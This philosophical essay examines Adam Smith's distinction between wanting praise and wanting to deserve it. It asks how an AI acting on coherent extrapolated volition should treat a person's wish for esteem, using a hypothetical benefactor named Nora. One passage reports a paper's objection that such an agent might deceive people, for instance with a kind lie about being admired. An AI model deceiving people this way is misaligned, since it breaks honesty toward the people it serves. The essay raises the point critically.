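# Wanting to be praised and wanting to deserve praise: which belongs to the person one wishes to be

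## The two desires and the question an extrapolation must answer

The love of praise is the desire for other people's good opinion. The love of praiseworthiness is the desire to deserve praise, whether or not anyone gives it. Adam Smith drew this distinction in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). It now matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals would have a very capable AI act on what people would want if they were closer to the people they wish to be, instead of on what they ask for. Most people want others to think well of them. It is much less clear whether that desire belongs to the person they wish to be, but such an AI would have to treat it one way or the other.

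### Nora's clinic

Suppose a woman named Nora pays for a clinic in her town. She wants it to heal people, she wants the healing to be truly her doing, and she wants the town to know.

Apart from her wish for the patients, Nora may have any of three desires about herself. If she loves praise, the town's admiration will satisfy her whether or not she has earned it. If she loves deserved praise, which Smith called the love of "just fame" and "true glory", she wants admiration only for what she really did. If she loves praiseworthiness, she wants to have done something that merits admiration, even if nobody ever hears of it. While she earns the admiration she gets, an observer cannot tell these desires apart, and perhaps Nora cannot either. The difference shows once the town's beliefs no longer match the facts.

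| What happens | Love of praise | Love of deserved praise | Love of praiseworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora pays, and the town credits Nora | met | met | met |
| Nora pays, and the town credits the mayor | not met | not met | met |
| The mayor pays, and the town credits Nora | met | not met | not met |
| The mayor pays, and the town credits the mayor | not met | does not arise | not met |

The clinic treats the same patients in every case, so Nora's wish that it heal people is always met. The entry "does not arise" appears because the love of deserved praise is conditional. Nora wants credit if she has earned it, and where she has done nothing she has no complaint. Smith used "vanity" in its strict sense only for enjoying or wanting praise that one knows is undeserved. Nora would be vain in this sense if she enjoyed the town's thanks for a clinic that she knew the mayor had paid for.

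### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to work out what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its builders could give it any aim. He explained the central idea through a man named Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred wanted the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him.

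Extrapolation is the step from Fred's decision to his volition. One takes a model of Fred's mind, changes something in it (here, by adding a single fact), and works out what the changed Fred would choose. Yudkowsky calls this procedure "the dynamic". He warns that calling something an extrapolation guarantees nothing, since one could replace Fred with a potted plant, read a message in the waving of its leaves, and call that an extrapolation too. Whether the result is Fred's volition depends on which changes the procedure makes.

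In the box example, the change is so small that Fred would agree to it at once. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code this Fred would want a superintelligence to have. Fred would first need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky offers three measures for such cases and calls them ad hoc.

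Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree; at medium distance they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious; at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, as when it has several probable outcomes. Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is a person who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he did not get one. Nora would be muddled about praise if a plaque with her name on it would embarrass her but not getting one would hurt her.

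He thinks friends can safely extrapolate each other's wishes only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people are poor at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He would let an AI extrapolate further, but not guess where spread and muddle are high.

### What the extrapolation changes

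Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this procedure to everyone, and the AI would act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. Yudkowsky states the changes in a sentence he calls poetic, then explains it clause by clause. "Knew more" covers cases like the diamond, and "thought faster" covers conclusions people would reach with more time or intelligence.

The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". A person's self-ideal is their conception of who they wish to be, and Yudkowsky uses an example to show how it might overrule a desire. Fred plans to murder a man named Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the rest is rationalization. Yet Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes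 to become a being who hates nobody. That hope would deepen over the years, even after he gave up the local myth in which he first expressed it. When the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. He adds that if people could routinely modify their own minds, Fred's later regret would seem no different in kind from his regret at having picked the wrong box.

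Fred's case is easy because all the findings about him support the same conclusion. For Nora's wish that the town know, an AI would have to establish each finding separately: whether she objects to the wish, whether that objection would last, and whether, if she came to care less about the town's opinion, she would be glad of the change or feel that she had lost something.

"We may want things we don't want to want", Yudkowsky writes. The standard account of such wants is in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, be without, or act on some first-order desire. Frankfurt gave special importance to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. His unwilling addict craves the drug, also wants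 to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. But a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but has no wish for it to lead him to take the drug. Nora could have a similar attitude to praise. She might be glad to be someone who warms to her neighbours' thanks, and still not want that warmth to determine whether the clinic goes up on the main square or in the poor quarter, where fewer people would see it.

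Frankfurt's levels do not settle which desires should prevail when they conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences shift as they deal with AI systems, makes this point about preferences in general. It describes them as layered, from momentary to long-term and from concrete to abstract, and says it is unclear which layer should be authoritative. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer gives great weight to the self-ideal. He distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we, being human, wish we were, and he wants the extrapolation to include both.

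He does not use "humane" to mean saintly, since his list of what he values in humanity includes naughtiness and juvenile mischief as well as compassion and fairness. Esteem, the favourable judgment of someone's qualities or conduct, is not on the list, and he never discusses the wish for it. But he once appeals to something close to that wish, when he asks programmers who might be tempted to override a working CEV whether they would not be "terribly ashamed to go down in history" as people who had meddled.

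The programmers also could not fill the gap with their own opinion of people who want applause. Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that they extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, and replies by asking how anyone came to judge compassion better. A human mind made that judgment, and the extrapolation should work from the judgment itself, as part of people's wish to be better. On this approach, only Nora's own ideal can count against her wish for praise, and the procedure has to start from the ideal she has now. It could also reduce the wish without deleting it, since Yudkowsky speaks of impulses that would merely "play lesser relative roles" in the people we wished we were. However, extrapolating someone's wish to be better may add considerable distance, and where people are undecided about what kind of person to become, that indecision affects many of their other choices.

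The condition that people "had grown up farther together" keeps the procedure from extrapolating each person in isolation. The AI would have to model how people argue with and influence one another, although it might leave out influences that people would judge not worth extending, such as Yudkowsky's example of the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The condition is nearly essential for extrapolating a wish that concerns other people's opinions, such as the wish to be praised.

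A further clause requires that the volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out what Fred's volition favours, the AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire included in it. This test is separate from the self-ideal. Nora might see nothing wrong with being a person who enjoys admiration, but still not want that enjoyment to count when someone decides on her behalf how the future should go. The clauses determine only what to ask about the wish for esteem, and leave open whether it would survive fuller knowledge and reflection.

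### The standing of the proposal

Yudkowsky wrote "This essay is already obsolete!" in the essay itself, and said it had become so in two days. He had confused CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement people want with CEV as an arrangement they might live under. He also withdrew some rules about how much agreement the AI would need before acting. He left the clauses about extrapolation unchanged, though he said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

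He did not. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a later account, from an explanatory website that carried much of his subsequent work. It presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence for anyone extremely confident they can align it, but far too hard for a first attempt, and says the first such AI should carry out some limited task instead. It lists the main directions of extrapolation as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. It does not list the wish to be a better person separately, and it concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control which others.

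The self-ideal reappears in Yudkowsky's most recent statement, a page titled *Aligned to whom?* in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares describe CEV there as their own attempt to answer the page's title question, and they again include the condition that people "were more the kind of person they wish they were". They also call the topic mostly a distraction at present, because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal.

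Other writers use the term more narrowly. LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, notes that people often use CEV for what an idealized version of a single person would want, with no AI involved. In this sense, one can ask about Nora's CEV. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, asked about Putin's. He imagined Putin with everything he wants, under no pressure to hold on to power, and free to become wiser and to learn any fact, and guessed that the outcome would probably be good. He granted that Putin probably loves "the adoration and the respect he gets to demand", but said that neither requires his admirers to suffer. One commenter objected that many people enjoy dominating others, which is a different pleasure from enjoying their respect. The title of a May 2026 post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*,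 takes the opposite view from Habryka's. Habryka and the commenter disagreed about whether cruel wishes would survive full reflection, and about how much harm they would do if they did. Neither asked whether the wish for adoration has any place in Putin's own ideal.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) challenges the assumption that a hypothetical, idealized state reflects people's values more truly than the messy preferences they express now. If that challenge is right, Nora's present wish for the town to know counts whether or not an idealized Nora would share it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor of its own programme for AI that supports human flourishing, but does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

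The objection in *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI to human aspirations, bears more directly on praise. It is that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so a CEV agent would deceive people if idealized humanity approved of some benevolent deception. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wants could not override. An AI that told Nora the kind lie that the whole town admired her would fall below that floor, whatever her extrapolated self thought of the lie. The floor rules out satisfying the wish for praise by deception, but leaves open whether an AI should honour the wish by honest means.

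### Three answers

A desire can count without being part of anyone's self-ideal. Arbital's stock example of an ordinary preference is pizza toppings. Few people's self-ideal includes a favourite topping, but a CEV-based AI would still let them choose the toppings they like. Under Yudkowsky's clauses, a desire stops counting when the self-ideal rejects it or when the person would not want it counted. The wish to be seen as good could therefore relate to Nora's self-ideal in three ways. It might be part of the ideal, if the person she hopes to be is someone her neighbours respect. It might be an error that the ideal would correct, as Fred's would correct his hatred. Or being well regarded might be good for Nora in the way that health is, and count in her favour even though she never thought of it as part of becoming a better person.

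The idea that the wish is "part of the ideal" is ambiguous. Nora can wish to be admired or wish to be a person who wants admiration, and it would not be strange for her to wish for one and dislike the other.

There are three views of what an extrapolation should do with the wish for praise. On the removal view, it should discard the wish. On the conditional view, it should keep the wish only as a wish for deserved praise, ranked below the love of praiseworthiness. This is close to Smith's own position, that deserving praise comes first and wanting deserved praise is permitted. On the esteem view, being well regarded is good in itself, so an extrapolation should honour the wish for it as such.

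Suppose Nora has paid for the clinic, the town credits the mayor, and an AI could correct the mistake without making anyone worse off. On the removal view, the AI has no reason to do so for Nora's sake, though it may have other reasons, such as the town's interest in the truth. On the conditional and esteem views, it does have a reason that concerns Nora. These two views disagree when the mayor has paid and the town thanks Nora. On the conditional view, the thanks give Nora nothing that an extrapolation of her should protect. On the esteem view, she has something of value, and correcting the record would take it from her, even if honesty and the mayor's claim to the credit are reason enough to correct it.

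## Smith's view: deserving praise comes first, and wanting deserved praise is permitted

Smith discusses the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness in the second chapter of Part III of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, a chapter he greatly enlarged for the 1790 edition. He begins by claiming that people naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", where "lovely" has its old sense of deserving love. Similarly, he thinks people want both to be praised and to deserve praise. He thinks these two desires resemble each other and often blend, but that the love of praiseworthiness does not come entirely from the love of praise.

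### From admiring others to judging oneself

Smith's first argument starts with how we feel about other people. When we admire people for their character and conduct, we want to be admirable in the same way. Smith calls this desire emulation. Suppose Nora admires a doctor who stayed in the town through an epidemic. She admires the doctor's courage, so to be like the doctor she has to be brave. A reputation for bravery would not be enough, because she did not admire the doctor for having a reputation. Smith concludes that we cannot be content merely to be admired for what others are admired for. We must at least believe that we are admirable for what makes them admirable.

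To form that belief, Nora has to look at herself from the outside, as she looked at the doctor. Smith thinks this depends on sympathy, his term for the capacity to imagine oneself in another person's situation and share their feelings. We approve of someone's conduct when we put ourselves in their place and can sympathize with their motives. To judge our own conduct, we imagine an impartial spectator, who knows what we did and why but has no stake in the matter, and ask whether that spectator could sympathize with our motives. Smith writes, "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons", one of whom judges the other.

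If we like what we see from there, we are content, and finding that real people see us in the same light "greatly confirms" our contentment. Smith's boldest claim about the order of the two desires is that in this case the love of praise seems to come largely from the love of praiseworthiness. Nora wants to be brave, so she is glad when her neighbours think she is. The words "in this case" limit the claim to people whose wish for praise began in emulation. A few paragraphs later, Smith says that nature also made other people's approval pleasant for its own sake.

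The argument works only for people who admire merit. Someone who envies a celebrity only for being famous wants fame rather than merit. Smith knew that people often admire others, particularly the rich, for things other than merit. Emulation could therefore lead a person to want to deserve praise without first wanting praise, but the argument does not show that this happens to everyone.

### Praise without merit, and merit without praise

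Smith next argues that a man who praises us for something we did not do, or for motives we did not have, "applauds not us, but another person". When the mayor has paid for the clinic and the town thanks Nora, the thanks are meant for whoever paid. Smith thinks such praise ought to hurt more than blame, because it reminds us of what we should be and are not. He compares it to compliments on a woman's painted complexion, which ought to make her think of how people would respond to her real one.

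Smith also has to explain how many people can enjoy praise they do not deserve. His examples are a liar who entertains company with adventures he never had, and a fop who puts on airs of rank. Each imagines how he looks to the people he has deceived, and admires himself from their position. Neither goes on to imagine how he would look if those people learned the truth. On this account, vanity and conscience involve the same power of imagination, but only the conscientious man imagines spectators who know the facts.

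The remark about applauding another person is about whom the praise really describes. It does not prove that the person who receives undeserved praise gains nothing from it. Later in the chapter, Smith allows that there may be some "well-founded pleasure" in learning that people thought us capable of a deed we did not do. Nora could reasonably be pleased that the town thought she was the kind of person who would build a clinic. But Smith adds that a wise man would think himself guilty of the greatest baseness if he did not correct the mistake immediately.

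The opposite case is merit that nobody praises. For Smith, a man who has acted well can look back on his conduct with satisfaction even if he knows that nobody will ever find out. He sees himself as others would if they were better informed, and he shares in an approval that only their ignorance prevents them from feeling. Smith supports this with the example of people who have given their lives for fame after death. They could never hear the applause, but imagining it moved them to overcome the fear of death. He sees no great difference between approval that will come too late for us to enjoy and approval that will never come but would if the world understood what we had done.

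A sceptic could object that if the satisfaction of unpraised merit consists in imagining applause, the love of praiseworthiness may just be the love of imagined praise. Smith can reply that the liar also imagines applause, but his pleasure depends on his audience not knowing the facts, while the deserving man's depends on what an audience would think if it did know them. If the facts about the deserving man's conduct changed, he would lose his pleasure even if nobody else noticed. Still, the sceptic is right that Smith never fully separates merit from other people's feelings. In the part of the book leading up to this argument, Smith says that people call virtue amiable because it makes others love it, and that all such descriptions refer to the sentiments of others. For Smith, to deserve praise is to be what informed and unbiased people would praise.

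Smith makes a parallel argument about guilt. He says that murderers whom nobody suspected have sometimes confessed, bringing on themselves the blame and punishment they had escaped. These confessions would be very hard to understand if people feared only blame, so Smith concludes that the horror of being blameworthy can completely overcome the fear of blame. However, he names no cases, and his explanation of the confessions complicates this conclusion. He thinks the murderers hoped to be viewed with compassion instead of horror and, if possible, to die forgiven. Nobody can forgive a crime they do not know about, so the murderers may also have confessed partly because they wanted other people's good will.

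### Wanting to seem fit for society and wanting to be fit for it

Smith says that nature gave people an original desire to please others and made approval agreeable for its own sake. This desire alone would only have made them wish to appear fit for society, so they would have imitated virtue and concealed vice. To make them anxious to be really fit, nature also had to give them a desire to be what ought to be approved of, or what they themselves approve of in others.

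This argument from purpose can show that a society would benefit if its members wanted to deserve praise, but it doesn't show that they have this desire or how they acquire it. Smith is cautious about how strong the desire is. He says that it seems to be stronger than the desire for praise in every well-formed mind, which leaves open how many minds are well formed.

From here Smith reaches the ranking that the conditional view adopts. For a wise man, deserving approval is always of the highest importance, approval he deserves may sometimes matter little, and approval he does not deserve never matters. These correspond to the three desires that Nora might have about her clinic.

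### What Smith concedes to praise

Smith ranks deserving praise above receiving it, but he allows people to want the praise they deserve. To want praise that is really due, he writes, is to want no more than an essential act of justice. He calls the love of just fame "not unworthy even of a wise man", including when the man wants fame for its own sake. Nora is therefore no greedier for wanting credit for her clinic than a lender is for wanting to be repaid. If the town credits the mayor instead, she has a legitimate complaint as well as a disappointment.

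Smith calls deserved praise a matter of justice, but he admires people who do not insist on it. A wise man, he thinks, sometimes neglects deserved praise or even despises it, most of all when he is certain that he acted well, and much anxiety about praise is usually a sign of some weakness. These positions are compatible if praise is like other debts, which a creditor may forgive although the debtor ought to pay. Smith thinks very few people can be satisfied with knowing privately that they have the qualities they admire unless others generally acknowledge it.

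Praise is also useful as evidence. Smith says that other people's agreement matters to us "exactly in proportion as we ourselves are more or less uncertain" about our own feelings and judgments. His moral example is a man who was angry about an injury to himself or a friend and afterwards worries that he went too far and wronged someone. He badly needs to hear what others think. Once he is satisfied that he behaved well, their opinion often matters less to him.

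Smith's best-known illustration compares poets with mathematicians. The beauty of a poem is a matter of taste, so a young poet can hardly ever be sure he has succeeded. Racine resolved to write no more for the stage after the public received his *Phaedra* coolly, and he used to tell his son that the most trivial criticism had hurt him more than the highest praise had ever pleased him. Thomas Gray, according to a story Smith repeats, never attempted another considerable work after a foolish parody of two of his odes. Mathematicians, by contrast, can prove their results. Smith knew Robert Simson of Glasgow and Matthew Stewart of Edinburgh, whom he considered the greatest mathematicians of his time, and never saw either troubled by the public's neglect of their work. He had also heard that the public ignored Newton's *Principia* for several years, and guessed that this did not disturb Newton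 for even a quarter of an hour.

He thinks this difference affects how the two groups behave. Mathematicians have little reason to form factions and are usually on good terms with one another. Uncertainty makes a person want an honest opinion, but it also makes arranging a favourable one more tempting. Poets form cabals to promote their friends and keep down their rivals, as Racine did in France and Addison did in England against Pope.

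The evidence for Smith's rule is a handful of anecdotes, some of them hearsay, and Newton is a poor example. The rule explains why people who are unsure of their own merit want others to judge it. It doesn't explain Newton, who was certain that his mathematics was sound but still fought Leibniz for years over who should get the credit for inventing the calculus.

Smith explains this other kind of wish with the example of a lawsuit. A man who has bribed all the judges may win his case, but their verdict cannot assure him that he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to find that out, he would never have bribed them. He did so because he also wanted to win. Similarly, if people valued praise only as proof that they deserved it, they would never try to get it unfairly, because such praise proves nothing. Yet people well above the common level have tried, so Smith infers that praise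 is "of some consequence upon its own account".

The inference is not conclusive, because someone might seek praise unfairly for money or office, and people can believe evidence they have rigged themselves. But it is hard to explain Racine's cabals entirely in these ways. The comparison also completes Smith's case that there are two desires. He uses emulation and unpraised merit to argue that the love of praiseworthiness is more than a disguised love of praise, and the bribed judges to argue that the love of praise is more than a search for evidence of merit.

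The two desires are separate but usually operate together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a good action. Smith says that the person who acted often does not know, and that observers almost never do. Observers therefore judge the motive according to their own habits of mind. Those who want to belittle the action attribute it to vanity, as Bernard Mandeville did with virtue in general, and the more generous attribute it to the love of what is honourable.

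### Why unjust blame hurts more than unearned praise pleases

Smith observes that people of ordinary good sense readily despise praise they have not earned, but serious and unjust blame can crush even people of unusual firmness. This is puzzling if merit matters most, because an innocent person should then be able to dismiss a false accusation as easily as a false compliment. Smith's example is Calas, whom the authorities at Toulouse broke on the wheel and burned for murdering his son, though he was innocent. With his last breath Calas seemed to protest less against the cruelty of the punishment than against the disgrace to his memory. When the monk attending him urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk himself could believe him guilty.

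Smith gives several reasons for the asymmetry. Pain is in general sharper than the corresponding pleasure. A person can also get rid of undeserved credit by refusing it, since nobody doubts a man who says that he did not do the admirable thing, whereas a man who denies a crime may not be believed. Finally, an innocent man knows perfectly well what he has done, but hardly anyone knows perfectly what he is capable of doing. When his neighbours find the charge credible, they raise a question about his character that he cannot completely answer by remembering the facts, so the rule about uncertainty applies to him too.

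The reason from self-knowledge fits Smith's theory well, but it does not fit Calas, since nothing in the story suggests that he doubted himself. He wanted the monk and the people who would remember him to have a true opinion of him. That is closer to the love of deserved praise, or to its negative counterpart, the wish to avoid undeserved blame.

Because of this asymmetry, Smith thinks a wise man may neglect praise he has earned, but in serious matters will take great care to avoid even the appearance of guilt, as long as this doesn't require him to do wrong or neglect a duty. Cicero had complained that people who despise glory are inconsistent if unjust reproach wounds them. Smith agrees that this looks inconsistent and traces the inconsistency to human nature. So Nora could stop caring whether the town gave her credit and still care very much if it wrongly believed she had stolen from the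 clinic. Smith's view gives more weight to the second concern, and an extrapolation that followed him would have to treat the two separately.

### The two tribunals

Smith brings these points together in an image of two courts. The lower court is other people, or "the man without", whose authority over us rests on our desire for actual praise and aversion to actual blame. The court of appeal is conscience, the supposed impartial spectator or "the man within", whose authority rests on our desire to be praiseworthy and aversion to being blameworthy. Conscience can humble our pride when others applaud us for something we did not do, and it can acquit us when they condemn us wrongly.

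When everyone around us loudly condemns us, the higher court of the imagined spectator may not be enough to console us, because he seems to give his opinion in our favour "with fear and hesitation". Smith compares him to the demigods of the poets, who are partly immortal and partly mortal. The only remaining comfort is then a third court, that of God, who cannot be deceived and will one day declare our innocence. For a person without that belief, only a change in what other people believe could fully repair the harm, so actual opinion matters more than one might expect from the ranking of the two desires.

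### What Smith changed in 1790

Smith changed his wording on the relation between the courts. In the *Advertisement to the Sixth Edition* (1790), he listed the first four chapters of Part III among the places where he had made his main changes. A Dublin printing of 1777 has the earlier version. It is also labelled the sixth edition on its title page, but it contains none of the 1790 additions.

Several arguments are almost identical in the two versions, including those about undeserved praise, unpraised merit and the guilty conscience. The passages on emulation, Calas, the poets and mathematicians, and the bribed judges are new in 1790. The most important difference is how Smith introduces the wish to deserve praise. In the earlier version, he begins with our desire for the approval of those we live with, and introduces deserving approval as something we need in order to satisfy that desire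 fully.

Smith then describes how conscience develops. A person who grew up alone could no more think about the beauty or ugliness of his own mind than about that of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people's expressions and behaviour provide that mirror. As children we want to please, and for some time we pursue the "impossible and absurd project" of winning everybody's good will. But we learn that pleasing one person often offends another, and that even the fairest conduct will obstruct somebody's interests. To defend ourselves against such partial judgments, we imagine a judge who is neither father, brother nor friend to anyone involved. Smith concludes that this inner judge's authority is "in a great measure derived" from the judgments of other people, even though he often reverses them.

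Smith removed that sentence from the 1790 edition, where he says that the two courts rest on principles that are akin but "different and distinct". He uses the phrase "in a great measure" again in the passage on emulation, where he says that the love of praise comes from the love of praiseworthiness.

Smith also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how well conscience can withstand other people's disapproval. In the earlier text he says that the disapproval of all mankind "is not capable of oppressing us" if our own conscience acquits us. By 1790 he had added the example of Calas, and he describes conscience as wavering when everyone else condemns us. The later version therefore gives the love of praiseworthiness a more independent basis, but makes it less able to protect the person who has it.

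The two statements about the courts do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about how conscience came to have its authority and the other is about the desire to which it now appeals. A king may found a court that later rules against him under the law. Smith also kept the image of society as a mirror in the 1790 edition, in the chapter just before this one. *Love Redirected* (Sivertsen 2017) cites the Smith scholar D. D. Raphael for the view that the editions differ in emphasis but not in the elements of the theory.

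Smith had good reasons to change the emphasis. Sir Gilbert Elliot had objected in 1759 that if moral judgment comes from society's attitudes, it is hard to see how anyone's conscience could disagree with the majority. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* suggests that Smith was still responding to Elliot when he revised his account of conscience in 1790. Sagar, in *Smith and Rousseau, after Hume and Mandeville*, points out that the distinction between praise and praiseworthiness was already in the first edition, and attributes its expansion to Smith's own theory. Smith held that morality grows out of long experience of judging others and being judged by them. A critic could infer that virtue is only a refined way of seeking approval, and Smith needed the distinction to block that inference.

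### Prior or redirected

Scholars disagree about which desire comes first. In *Adam Smith and the Character of Virtue* (2009), Ryan Patrick Hanley held that Smith postulates a love of praiseworthiness "both logically and temporally prior" to the love of praise. He read Smith as answering Rousseau, who thought that commercial society makes people live in the opinion of others until seeming good replaces being good. As Sagar quotes him, Hanley saw the love of praiseworthiness as a kind of inoculation that nature gives people before society can corrupt them.

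This reading fits the 1790 text, where Smith says that nature endowed people with the desire to be what ought to be approved of. It also explains how a person could resist a whole society that admired the wrong things. If the person's wish to deserve praise came entirely from that society's approval, it is not obvious why the wish would ever lead them to oppose the society.

Sivertsen thinks Hanley's claim of priority is "almost certainly false". Nobody can want to be praiseworthy without first seeing that being praised and deserving praise are different. We learn this by looking at ourselves from the outside, which we begin to do because we want other people's approval. Sivertsen also considers a weaker version of Hanley's claim, that both desires are equally basic. He grants that much of the 1790 text supports it, but notes that Smith calls only the desire to please "original".

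In Sivertsen's own account, the love of praiseworthiness is the love of praise redirected. We first try to predict what other people will think of us, then consider what they would think if they knew all the facts, and finally what they should think if they were also impartial. At each stage the imagined spectator becomes more independent of real ones. Throughout, we want what Smith calls mutual sympathy, in which each person can enter into the other's feelings. A child wants it with parents and companions, and a mature adult also wants it with the part of himself that acts as an impartial spectator. The mature desire can oppose the one it grew from, because it leads away from praise whenever praise does not match merit. This account lets Sivertsen accept both the earlier wording and the later.

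Redirection explains how people acquire the wish to deserve praise, which Hanley's reading treats as natural. Sivertsen finds support for this explanation in studies of how children's sense of fairness develops. Redirection also explains why the inner judge falters when people generally condemn us, since we learned to judge from the same people.

Sivertsen's reading has more difficulty with emulation. It treats the opening passages of the 1790 chapter as describing how the two desires are related once a person has both. But Smith writes there that emulation "is originally founded in our admiration of the excellence of others", which is a claim about origins. A girl who watches a firefighter at work may want to be brave before it occurs to her that anyone might praise her for it. She would still need to learn from other people how to judge whether she had become brave. The most plausible reading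 may therefore combine the two accounts. The wish to resemble the people we admire need not come from the wish to please, but we learn to tell whether we resemble them by living among people who judge us. This would also explain why Smith wrote that the love of praiseworthiness is "by no means derived altogether" from the love of praise, which allows it to be partly derived.

Another problem concerns the object of the redirected desire, which Sivertsen summarizes as doing what one believes is right. Suppose a dishonest accountant stole Nora's donation, the mayor quietly replaced the money, and Nora never found out. She believes she built the clinic, and her inner spectator approves. But by Smith's definition she does not have what she wants, because she wanted to be the person who deserves the credit, and she is not. The desire has to aim at the judgment of a spectator who knows the facts,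 and Nora's imagined spectator may not know them.

According to Sivertsen, Hanley revised his claim at a workshop in Oslo in 2015, saying he would now call the love of praiseworthiness lexically prior. This means that whenever the two desires conflict, the wish to deserve praise should take priority, however much praise is at stake. Sivertsen accepts this as an account of Smith's ranking but adds that it does not explain how people come to rank the desires that way. The conditional view depends only on the ranking, not on how people come to hold it.

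The history matters more to the removal view. If nature gives people a separate love of praiseworthiness, Nora could lose all interest in her neighbours' opinion and still care as much about deserving praise. If that love grew out of her wish for their approval, it might still outlast the wish, as an adult can keep a language after losing touch with the people who taught it. But without that wish, she would lose a check on her own judgment. Sivertsen warns that insensitivity to actual praise and blame, which he calls moral arrogance, can lead people astray as surely as vanity can. He also quotes a passage from Smith's first edition that compares the imagination to a flattering mirror that hides the blemishes in our characters. Other people can often see those blemishes, so even someone who cares only about deserving praise has a reason to care what they think.

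## The case for removing the wish for praise

Smith lets Nora want the credit she has earned, provided she cares more about earning it. On the removal view, an extrapolation should discard even that wish. Since antiquity, philosophers have distrusted the wish for praise for several independent reasons. Someone who does good in order to be seen has no reason to do it unseen. Praise seems to add nothing to the deed being praised. And an act done for honour may lack moral worth even when it helps people. Bernard Mandeville, the satirist whom Smith set out to refute, went further, claiming that the wish to deserve praise is itself a disguised wish to get it. If he was right, there is no separate wish to deserve praise that Smith could rank above the wish for praise.

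### A motive that needs an audience

The best-known attack on the wish for praise is a speech by Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic* who wants Socrates to prove that justice is worth having for its own sake. At the start of Book II, Glaucon asks whether Socrates wants really to persuade his listeners or only to seem to have persuaded them. He then applies the same contrast to the just man, separating being just from seeming just.

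Glaucon argues that people act justly only because they cannot get away with injustice, though he hopes Socrates can defeat this position. He tells of Gyges, a shepherd who found a ring that could make him invisible and used it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. He adds that people would think anyone who had the ring and never misused it was an idiot, but would still praise him to one another's faces for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

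Glaucon then asks which of two men is happier. The perfectly unjust man has the greatest reputation for justice, while the perfectly just man is thought the worst of men until he dies. Glaucon takes away the just man's good name because people give honours and rewards to those who seem just. While a man receives them, nobody can tell whether he loves justice or only these benefits.

A person who cares only about praise has no reason to behave well while wearing the ring, and he has a reason to behave badly in the just man's position, where his neighbours condemn him for doing right. If Nora cared only about the town's admiration, she would have no reason to replace the clinic's failing steriliser, which no visitor sees, and would have some reason to spend the money on the front of the building instead.

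Glaucon's stories do not isolate the wish for praise, however. The ring protects its owner from punishment as well as blame, so a man who would steal while wearing it may otherwise be held back only by fear of prison. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people behave as Glaucon predicts. But part of his point holds whatever the results, because a desire to be seen doing good cannot by itself move anyone to do good unseen.

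Glaucon's test does not show that the just man would be better off without the desire for praise. Glaucon takes away the man's reputation to find out what else moves him, just as an optician covers one eye to test the other without supposing that the patient would see better with only one. If the just man passes, he loves justice enough to do without honour, but he may still have wanted it.

### A vice that restrains other vices

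In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine examines a society that relied on the wish for praise. He says the early Romans loved glory so ardently that they repressed every other desire for its sake, including the love of wealth, and put their country's safety before their own. He still counts the love of praise as a vice, and describes people who use it to restrain baser desires as "not indeed yet holy, but only less base".

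Augustine draws part of his evidence from what the Romans did to get glory. Heroic men, he says, prayed for wars so that they could display their courage, and the historian Sallust praised Caesar for wanting a new war for that reason. The Romans also built the temples of Virtue and Honour close together, from which Augustine infers that even good Romans valued virtue as a means to honour. He thinks honour should come to virtue unsought, and that even Cato, whom he considered much nearer to true virtue than Caesar, should have waited for the state to offer him the honours he sought. Augustine also says that a person who wants glory seeks it either by "the true way" or by deceit, "wishing to appear good when he is not".

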